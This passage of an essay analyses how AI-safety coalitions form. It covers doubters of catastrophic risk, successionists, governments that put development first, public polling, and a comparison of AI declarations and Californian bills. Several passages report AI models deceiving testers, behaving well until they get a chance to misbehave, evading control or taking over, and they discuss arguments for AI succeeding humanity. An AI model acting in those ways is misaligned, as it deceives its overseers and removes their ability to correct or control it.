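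How many members the coalition would lose over the personhood clause depends on how many people care enough to refuse to sign. If 57 of every 100 potential signatories thought that AIs might deserve moral consideration, and one in five of those refused over the clause, the coalition would lose about 11. The clause could still enlarge the coalition if it attracted more than 11 others, perhaps from churches that regard personhood as uniquely human. The published poll results don't help to estimate either number, because they include nothing on the clause.

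The declaration might have kept most of its benefit without denying AI personhood. Its other principles already require off-switches and stop companies from using AI to escape liability. Those two requirements cover the main safety reasons for denying personhood, and someone who believes that AI systems may have moral standing could sign them.

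## Who does not accept the goal, and why

The case for a minimal agreement depends on nearly everyone wanting to avoid catastrophe and being willing to act to prevent it. A few people in AI say they could accept human extinction. Many more want to avoid catastrophe but think it is too unlikely to base policy on, or care more about other goals, such as curing disease, staying ahead of China or bringing AI to poor countries.

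### Doubts about the danger

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform the world over decades, as electricity did. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative risk".

Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk from misalignment may be zero and that research could show it. They see uncertainty about misalignment as similar to uncertainty about the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements settled which. An analyst's estimate of a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it reflects how unpredictable events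 are, and more observation will not remove much of that uncertainty.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk may be zero because organisations extend trust to machines gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. An AI could behave well in tests until it had a chance to misbehave, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. But they consider this an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, since defenders can examine the system's internals and use other AI to detect deception.

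They favour resilience, which means strengthening the defences that an attacker or a faulty AI would have to get through. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the model cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, so email filters and secure browsers protect people better than limits on the model. They would also screen purchases that could help someone make a bioweapon. They want to decentralise AI because they think a company powerful enough to bring down civilisation is a bigger problem than the accident it might cause. On this point they are closer to the critics of a minimal agreement than to its supporters.

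The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including that policymakers can set speculative risks aside. The asteroid example arguably supports the project on that point. Astronomers could find out cheaply whether YR4 would hit, years before it arrived, whereas the first conclusive evidence of misalignment might be the catastrophe itself. An AI could also do damage during testing, before any organisation had decided to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, although an army in a hurry may not extend trust gradually.

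They have since clarified the argument without abandoning it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that resilience is also important for more diffuse risks, and that the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology". In slides for a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answers the question of how prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

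A person can doubt superintelligence and still criticize the companies trying to build it. The computer scientist Cal Newport does both in his essay *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He objects to the eccentric way a small group of companies pursues AI, and thinks innovation could continue with much less collateral damage if they changed their approach. He could support many limits on those companies without sharing the fear of superintelligence that motivates them.

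### What the doubters and their opponents agree on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025) lists eleven points on which Narayanan and Kapoor agree with three of the people behind *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find so few.

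Five of the points are forecasts, and most of them involve "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. According to these forecasts, AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but things will not be normal at all if companies develop and deploy it within the next decade. AI will soon match human experts on most existing tests, but it may still fail at mundane tasks such as booking a flight, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade. AI will also be at least as big a deal as the internet.

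The other six are closer to policy:

- alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned
- today's AI must not control critical systems on its own
- developers should be open about safety and submit to independent audits
- governments need enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing
- the spread of AI through the economy is generally good
- very rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous

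The two sides reach several of these conclusions for different reasons, as the table shows.

| Shared point | Narayanan and Kapoor | The *AI 2027* group |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | They do not expect it any time soon | They only just agree: their median dates are 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| AI will soon do very well on existing tests | The tests are a poor guide to real work | Some of the tests are important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research |
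| Nobody should rely on alignment alone | Other controls will help manage the effects of AI | Other controls will probably fail once AI is far beyond human ability |
| Secret, rapid improvement would be dangerous | A shortage of real-world data will probably limit it | It could lead to an intelligence explosion |

This is a good example of what Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement. Someone who expects superintelligence within ten years and someone who doesn't expect it at all can both demand audits and whistleblower protection. They did so without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, which suggests that a coalition can start work before settling that question.

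But the list does not include a halt or a ban on superintelligence. Everything on it demands little enough to be worth doing even if the danger turns out to be small. The third row of the table also shows where the agreement could break down. If a company announced a system far beyond human ability and promised to contain it with monitoring and restricted access, Narayanan and Kapoor might examine the restrictions, while the *AI 2027* group would expect them to fail. Some of the shared forecasts are already out of date. All five thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by late 2026 it was proving major results in mathematics.

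### Delay as the greater harm

Other people object to caution because, if advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it means that people will die who would otherwise have lived. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) calls deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year. At that rate, about 10% of the people alive today would die during a 14-year delay in advanced AI. The assumption most favorable to the argument against delay is that AI would prevent all of these deaths. On that assumption, and counting only people alive today, a 14-year delay that removed a 10% risk of extinction would prevent about as many deaths as it caused, so 14 years is the longest delay worth accepting to remove that risk. For a 1% risk, the limit is about 16 months. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, the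 limit for a 1% risk rises to almost 14 years.

On these figures, the argument from delay is a serious objection to a halt lasting decades but a weak one to a pause of a few months. It is strongest against a delay that nobody uses to make AI safer, because people would die during it and the risk would be the same at the end.

People who regard extinction as terrible could still disagree completely about pausing AI development, depending on whether they count people who don't exist yet. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if future people count, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He also noted that someone who cares only about people already alive has much more reason to hurry.

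A second argument against delay is that a rival would use the time to get ahead. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) points out that American officials can describe any slowdown in American AI as dangerous once they treat their country's technological lead as a matter of national security.

An official can sincerely want to avoid catastrophe and still choose to race China. Suppose he thinks racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe but otherwise secures an American lead, while slowing down alone would cut the risk to 4% but leave China ahead. If he values catastrophe at 0 and survival with an American lead at 1, racing is worth 0.9, and slowing down is worth 0.96 times the value he gives to survival with a Chinese lead. He will race if he thinks a Chinese lead is even 7% worse than an American one. If a treaty slowed both countries, kept the risk at 4% and left America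 ahead, it would be worth 0.96 to him, so he would prefer it to racing if he believed China would comply.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries have to race in this way. Accidents with civilian AI mostly hurt the country that regulates it badly, so a government gains little by being careless. They compare civilian AI with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. The comparison is reasonable for hospitals and self-driving cars, but it doesn't cover military AI, which they leave out.

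### Those who would accept AI succeeding humanity

Successionists believe that AI should replace humans, or at least that it would be acceptable if it did. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec pictured intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. This comparison is the most attractive part of the view, since parents do not expect to control their children forever, and many would be glad to see their children surpass them. If what matters is that minds think, create and enjoy life, insisting that they be human seems parochial.

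Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has said that human extinction caused by AI could be acceptable. If humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK" (quoted in Dan Hendrycks's essay *Suicidal Compassion*, AI Frontiers, September 2026). He has also called AI's succession of humanity inevitable and said that people should prepare for it without fear.

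Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good. Death is inevitable too, and most people still try to postpone it. Comparing the machines to children also assumes that they would inherit something their makers value. An AI that escaped control might fill the universe with things that no one, including Sutton, would care about. A careful successionist therefore has good reasons to want alignment solved before any succession.

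Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement, and he is more worried about utilitarians than about people like Sutton. Total utilitarians want the greatest total wellbeing and do not care which species enjoys it. If AIs could feel more pleasure than humans from the same resources, Hendrycks argues, the theory implies that AIs should get the resources even if humans died out. He thinks this view is common at AI companies, and points to senior people at Anthropic with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible. He adds that its adherents hold leading positions on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

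He concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse human extinction, but argues that they might accept a risk of it. Suppose voters decided to keep humans in charge of every part of society. An insider who thought this would waste an enormous amount of future happiness might release an AI able to take over, with no guarantee that humans would survive.

The evidence for the charge is mixed. Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals could accept human extinction because AI will be morally superior, and another 5% because it will be fitter to survive. If the groups do not overlap, the total is about 15%, which would be alarming, but this is one person's estimate. Hendrycks's evidence about named individuals is mostly their personal and professional connections, and many effective altruists worry about extinction more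 than almost anyone else.

One of Hendrycks's examples comes from Carl Shulman and Bostrom, who discuss a compromise in which AIs with a huge capacity for wellbeing receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. He compares the human share to a terrarium, though 0.01% of the stars in the Milky Way is at least ten million. Nobody would have to die in that future, so it could pass a test that only ruled out extinction. It would fail the minimal criterion if humans had permanently lost control.

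Hendrycks's case is stronger on control. He quotes the utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who argues for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. Someone with that view could sincerely promise never to cause extinction, but could not promise to keep humans in control forever. An agreement that forbade only extinction would never reveal this disagreement.

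The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity (testimony on openparliament.ca). He also gave more ordinary motives for building it, including money and the belief that someone else will do it anyway. People with these different motives may build the same system.

In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, responded to a wave of criticism of the movement, including a White House memo that accused it of caring more about shrimp than about families. He said the movement's ideas are strange enough that people sometimes genuinely misread them, and that for many years much more of its money has gone to global health and development than to AI. His reply corrects the caricature, but it does not show what the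 movement's members at AI companies would do if human control and total wellbeing conflicted.

Utilitarians can add that nobody knows whether AIs will have any wellbeing, or whether it will be positive, so replacing humanity with them would be reckless even by utilitarian standards. The charge also fits badly with the conduct of one prominent target, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. He now distances himself from the movement, and in September 2026 he again called for an industry-wide slowdown and outside audits.

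Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead.

### Governments that put development first

The United Nations has mostly treated AI as a question of access. In March 2024 its General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American resolution on using AI for sustainable development. The resolution covers only civilian AI. It warns of digital divides, discrimination, accidents and malicious use, but does not mention extinction. That July, the assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity, again without a vote.

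A health minister in a country with too few doctors has good reasons to put access to AI ahead of avoiding catastrophe. Her country trains no frontier models, so its restraint would do almost nothing to reduce the risk. If AI could read scans in villages that have no radiologist, a halt would greatly harm her patients. She might also suspect that a safety treaty would leave the existing owners of advanced AI in charge of it permanently. She still cares about preventing extinction, but she would probably want guaranteed access in return for signing.

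The American government puts development first for a different reason. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), presents the removal of earlier AI policies as the start of a new era of innovation and lists an order meant to protect companies from inconsistent state laws.

In September 2026, after two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). He then wrote that "Whoever wins AI, wins" and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to The New Daily's *Trump: Only AI safeguard needed is 'high IQ president'* (2026). TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) presents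 his remarks as a response to Amodei's call for a slowdown.

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Trump quickly rejected an international AI slowdown, and that his administration fears losing ground to China and a fall in the stock market. On 22 September he told the United Nations that he would encourage AI rather than rein it in, and that American documents would call it "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). A week later he met technology executives. *President Trump Notes Super Intelligence Team Four Points*, by the conservative blogger Sundance (2026), reported that the group had produced a four-point outline of internal safeguards and safety checks.

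By mid-November Trump was calling AI "superior intelligence" and presenting himself as its indispensable guardian, according to *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (Cash, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax, because an intelligence superior to ours would presumably need guarding. Trump accepts that someone should have power over AI companies, and says the government already has plenty. But he wants the safeguard to be a president rather than a rule, so his answer to who should control advanced AI favours himself.

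In the same month, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a much more anxious account. The essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*.

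An essay in a party journal makes it harder for American opponents of a treaty to claim that nobody in Beijing takes the danger seriously. But it is not a law, and foreign governments can't learn from it what China would give up. Opponents can still argue that China would like America to slow down first.

### How many people share the fear

Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. In May 2023, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,415 American adults whether AI poses risks to humanity, and 61% agreed. The questions differ too much to show a trend, and "moderate" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another. Still, the fear was widespread in both years.

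The Seismic Foundation's research suggests that fear of extinction can be common without being people's top concern. A politician who reads only the Politico figure may overestimate voters' enthusiasm for an expensive safety measure once they know what it costs.

AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others about the same outcome caused specifically by an inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so these answers are rough impressions rather than calculations.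 But both medians are far from zero, as are the answers in the later survey that Alexander cited.

Neither survey asked researchers whether they would mind extinction, so Critch's figures are the only estimate here of how many people in AI could accept it. Even by his figures, about 85% could not accept it on either of the two grounds he gives.

### Which disagreement threatens a coalition

Doubt about the danger limits what a coalition can ask for more than it limits who can join, because doubters can still support measures that demand little. Suppose an inspection scheme would halve the risk of extinction. Someone who puts that risk at 10% expects the scheme to save about 410 million lives on average. Someone who puts it at 0.1% expects it to save about 4 million, which still easily justifies paying for inspectors. But the doubter will leave if the coalition proposes a halt that closes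 data centres for twenty years.

Evidence can also change a doubter's mind. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, have said that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively. Such evidence would not change Sutton's position, because he could accept that the danger is real and still not object to the result.

People who reject the goal are probably too few to stop a treaty, but a handful could do great harm from inside a frontier developer. Audits and divided control are a better defence than asking employees about their philosophy, because someone willing to end humanity might also lie about it. The same checks would catch someone who was only careless.

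The more immediate threat to a coalition comes from governments that want to survive but care more about winning. The United States can block a halt by refusing to take part, regardless of what 63% of its people think about the risk. Better evidence of danger might not be enough to change its position, because an official who believes the race is deadly may conclude that his side should win it. To support a halt, he would also need a way to check that China had stopped.

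## Does a shorter statement bring in more parties?

In the earlier invented negotiations, extra clauses could either lose or gain members. Campaigners, governments and company employees have published statements on AI since 2023 that differ in length and in what they demand, so comparing them gives some idea of what happens in practice.

The table compares seven of them. The word counts leave out titles and lists of names, and all but the two shortest are approximate.

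| Text | Date | Length | What it asks for | Who signed | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | 22 words | Making extinction risk from AI a global priority | Safety advocates, heads of frontier developers, a few AI ethicists | Governments, Meta's leaders |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 1,300 words | Cooperation on understanding frontier risks | 28 governments and the EU | Russia, most small countries |
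| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | 800 words | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 governments, the EU and the African Union Commission | The US and the UK |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | 30 words | A conditional prohibition on superintelligence | Safety advocates, religious leaders, public figures of left and right | Governments, heads of frontier developers |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Seven themes | Trustworthy AI with widely shared benefits | 86 governments and two international organisations | No major AI power |
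| Pro-Human AI Declaration | March 2026 | 850 words | 33 principles, including the same prohibition | Safety advocates, AI ethicists, unions, churches, one senior Microsoft executive | Governments, frontier developers as organisations |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | 155 words | American support for tools that could slow AI later | Employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic's chief executive | xAI; the letter was for employees only |

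### Two short texts with different demands

The extinction statement and the Statement on Superintelligence differ in length by only eight words, so length can't explain why different people signed them. The extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, commits its signatories to no policy. Its first 50 signatories include Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They also include four scientists at Chinese institutions, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the head of Google's centre for responsible AI.

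The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. It had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. The Center for AI Safety described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They include Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pope's adviser on AI and five Nobel laureates.

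No head of a frontier developer appears to have signed the Superintelligence Statement. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reports that Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, wrote to the chief executives of all the major American developers but didn't expect them to sign. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists none of them among the notable signatories. A later post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, urged Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei to sign because each had said either that he would slow down if he could or that he wished for more time.

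Amodei signed the 22-word statement in 2023 and the 155-word *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, but apparently not the 30-word statement in 2025. Although it is the longest of the three, *Pacing the Frontier* asks only that the American government support work on ways to pace AI development. The simplest explanation is that he objected to the prohibition in the 2025 statement, though his view of the danger may have changed over the three years.

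In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the AI commentator Zvi thinks the drafters made the letter about as strong as they could without losing important names. They asked for preparation rather than action, wrote "pacing" instead of "pause", and did not spell out the existential threat. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the phrase "emerging risks" lets readers think of today's hacking incidents while signatories think of machines replacing humanity. Zvi agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate and thinks it was right. Stix and Maas had warned against agreeing on a phrase, but this phrase at least comes with a concrete request.

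Leaving things out can also put people off. The policy writer Dean Ball criticised the Statement on Superintelligence, arguing that any workable version of the ban would be much less pleasant to sign and might need a global body with unchecked power. Tegmark replied that people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball was unconvinced, but in 2026, when he was working at OpenAI, he signed the longer letter.

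Even the people who signed the 30-word statement did not all think they were asking for the same thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports a poll released with the statement. In it, 30% of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only once it was safe and controllable. The organisers combined these answers into 64% support. Someone who never wants superhuman AI developed might feel cheated if scientists declared superintelligence safe and the prohibition ended.

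The poll that accompanied the Pro-Human AI Declaration suggests how much support a statement loses by making a specific demand. Hardin reports that 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, while the Future of Life Institute reports that 69% supported prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe. The two questions differ in more than how much they ask for, so the prohibition may not explain the whole 14-point gap. Still, 69% is a large majority for a policy that almost no frontier developer would accept.

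### What governments would sign

Governments have signed much longer texts. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) reports that the first summit declaration is about 1,300 words long. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but also covers bias, privacy, sustainable development and help for poorer countries. The United States, Britain and China all signed it. The declaration allows approaches to differ with national circumstances, so a government could sign without changing any law.

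The Paris statement of February 2025 is shorter than the Bletchley declaration, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a copy that lists 58 countries, including China. The list includes 22 of the 28 countries at Bletchley and 36 others. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey were also at Bletchley but are not on it. Paris therefore gained countries overall but lost the United States, which has the leading AI companies.

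The Americans reportedly objected to mentioning existential risk, the one subject that a minimal agreement would keep. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a *Times* report that they wanted no reference to it, to the United Nations or to AI's effects on the environment. The final text leaves out existential risk but includes the other two. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the Americans also disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and diversity.

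A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Cutting the references to diversity and the United Nations might have won over the United States, but Britain wanted more in the text.

A year later, both governments signed the New Delhi Declaration. ThePrint (2026) also lists China and Russia among the signatories, and describes a text in seven parts that calls for sharing the benefits of AI equitably. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. More governments signed it than signed at Bletchley or Paris, although it is not short and covers more than catastrophe.

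The Paris statement was hardly more demanding, so a lack of commitments alone doesn't seem to explain why governments sign. The Trump administration probably objected to the language in Paris. A government that tells its voters it opposes diversity programmes and international bureaucracy will find it embarrassing to sign a statement praising them, even if nobody ever enforces it.

### Adding clauses to a prohibition

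The Pro-Human AI Declaration comes closest to a direct test of whether extra clauses put off signatories. Its third principle nearly repeats the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence, and it adds 32 other principles. The Future of Life Institute organised both texts, less than five months apart. Bannon, Beck, Rice, Bengio, Russell and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim signed both, so the additions did not drive away the best-known conservatives or scientists.

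By 5 December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations supported the declaration. Anyone could sign the 2025 statement, whereas the declaration invites organisations and prominent individuals, so the statement's far larger total doesn't mean that the declaration's extra clauses put off 70,000 people. Many of the declaration's supporters are unions and campaign groups, which have more reason to join over clauses on jobs, children and legal liability than over a distant superintelligence.

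The most surprising signatory of the declaration is Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that he would lead a new superintelligence team and build frontier models. He presumably believes his version of superintelligence could satisfy the declaration's conditions. Suleyman has also argued against treating AI systems as people, so the clause against AI personhood may have made the long text more attractive to him than the prohibition alone. If so, adding a clause gained a signatory from the part of industry that is hardest to recruit.

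The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American federation of unions, thought even 33 principles left out too much. It supported the spirit of the principles but published a supplement with eight policies of its own, including stronger collective bargaining and a voice for workers in AI research. It also rejected the idea that adopting AI is inevitable. A one-sentence statement about extinction would have included much less of what it wanted.

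### Two Californian bills

Laws are a harder test than statements because companies have to obey them. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both to deal with catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

SB 1047 would have applied mainly to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing power to train. Their developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In August 2024, partly to meet Anthropic's objections, Wiener dropped a proposed new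 regulator and the threat of perjury charges. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, while Musk supported it.

SB 53 drops SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing dangerous models. Large frontier developers must instead publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Both bills run to many pages, so companies cared about the change in requirements rather than length.

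The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of these things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
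- evaded the control of its developer or user

In one respect this definition is much wider than the minimal criterion, since a disaster that killed 60 people would count. But it would not cover a company taking control of an economy if nobody died and no property was damaged. The words "single incident" also exclude gradual disempowerment and any number of separate wrongful arrests. The law therefore does not resolve the dispute over concentrated power.

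The weaker bill attracted more industry support. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. OpenAI and Meta had fought SB 1047 and did not endorse SB 53, but both reacted favourably after Newsom signed it. Some trade groups remained opposed. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a prominent critic of SB 1047, helped lead the expert group that Newsom set up after vetoing the bill, and Wiener drew on the group's report for SB 53.

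Newsom gave a reason for the veto that doesn't fit this account. He said that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. If that was his real reason, SB 1047 failed because it covered too little. But he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, so narrow coverage alone was not enough to make him refuse a bill. SB 53's lighter duties and a further year of argument probably both helped it become law.

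The lead lawmakers behind three state laws of this kind do not think the laws are sufficient. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged frontier developers to agree on a common pace and wrote that coordinated pacing was likely the only mechanism capable of preventing a catastrophe. Lightening the burden helped SB 53 become law, but it also removed the duty to hold back a dangerous model, the requirement closest to what these lawmakers now want.

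### Chinese and Western scientists

In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, scientists from rival countries have agreed on considerably more than the one-sentence extinction statement. Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in England in October 2023. Bengio, Russell and Zhang had already signed the extinction statement.

In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. They also agreed that no system should be able to mislead its developers about whether it could do these things. At a meeting in Venice that September, participants proposed international emergency planning and research into verification. In Shanghai in July 2025,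 they called on developers to assure governments that their systems are safe before deploying them, and on countries to set red lines that others could verify.

A text can evidently become more specific without losing its Chinese or Western signatories, which suggests that an international agreement doesn't have to be vague. But the organisers choose whom to invite, and scientists who already fear catastrophe are the most likely to accept. A professor at Tsinghua or Berkeley also loses little if governments ban self-improving AI, whereas a frontier developer might lose its main product. After the dialogues, governments have one less excuse not to negotiate, but it is still unclear what they would give up.

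### Partisan allies

Much of the breadth of the Statement on Superintelligence came from people with strong partisan loyalties. By late 2026, safety advocates disagreed about whether such allies helped. Some worried that if one party adopted the cause, the other party's supporters would turn against it, and that donors who funded partisan groups would alienate the other side. If they were right, that would be a reason to keep both the goal and the language as neutral as possible.

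The LessWrong writer garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, replies that partisan support does little harm to a cause that is already popular. A politician who takes up such a cause looks better without making the cause look worse. President Trump backed down over tariffs and his occupation of Minneapolis under intense partisan criticism, and the criticism hurt him because both policies were unpopular. When the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wing users said they disliked him but agreed. Garrison adds that many of the biggest audiences are partisan, and recommends funding right-wing groups concerned about AI risk for the same reasons.

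These examples were chosen to support the argument, and American opinion on climate change is an obvious case against it. Republicans and Democrats held fairly similar views on it in the early 1990s, then moved far apart as their leaders did. Opinion on AI could follow either pattern. In the poll described earlier, majorities of both parties' voters wanted AI companies restrained, which favours garrison's argument, but opinion on a new subject can change quickly once party leaders signal their positions to supporters.

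Conservative signatures have not yet changed the administration's position. Transformer notes that Moore, who signed in 2025, was one of Trump's earliest evangelical supporters, and that the White House's AI adviser had accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering" a week before. A year later, Trump still opposed a slowdown. Perhaps the allies were too few or the issue too minor. If so, garrison's remedy of more partisan pressure could still work.

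A short statement at least lets partisans support the same demand without belonging to the same organisation. Humans First quickly stopped being a cross-party group, which suggests that this is a useful advantage.

### How to find out

These cases suggest that a text's requirements matter more than its length, but they are few and nobody designed them as a test. The organisers chose whom to approach, and sometimes wrote the text with the people they hoped would sign. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI helped shape the language of *Pacing the Frontier*, so the company's endorsement partly reflects its own drafting. The absence of most frontier developers from the Pro-Human AI Declaration is weak evidence about long texts, because nobody invited them.

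Refusals would be better evidence, but organisers rarely publish them. *Pacing the Frontier* is a partial exception because outsiders could estimate how many people could have signed. In one early count that Zvi reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. It isn't known how many of the others disagreed, feared trouble at work or hadn't seen the letter on its first day.

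Signing a statement also requires little commitment. O'Brien recalls that Musk signed the March 2023 call for a pause while quietly founding his own AI company, so a coalition that counted him as a supporter would have misjudged what he was about to do.

Timing is another difficulty. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei each published proposals for regulating frontier AI within five weeks of one another in the summer of 2026. They might now accept clauses they would have refused in 2025. The Future of Life Institute could easily check this by offering them the same 30 words again. If they signed, that would show that the text itself was not too demanding.

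An experiment could separate the effect of a statement's length from the effect of what it asks of signatories. Researchers could recruit 400 real organisations and send each of them one of four texts at random, two about 30 words long and two about 800. At each length, one text would ask only for a statement of concern, and the other would commit the organisation to supporting a prohibition. The researchers would publish the names of those that signed, so that the choice had some consequence. Comparing the 200 organisations that received a short text with the 200 that received a long one would isolate the effect of length, and comparing responses to the two requests would isolate the effect of what was asked.

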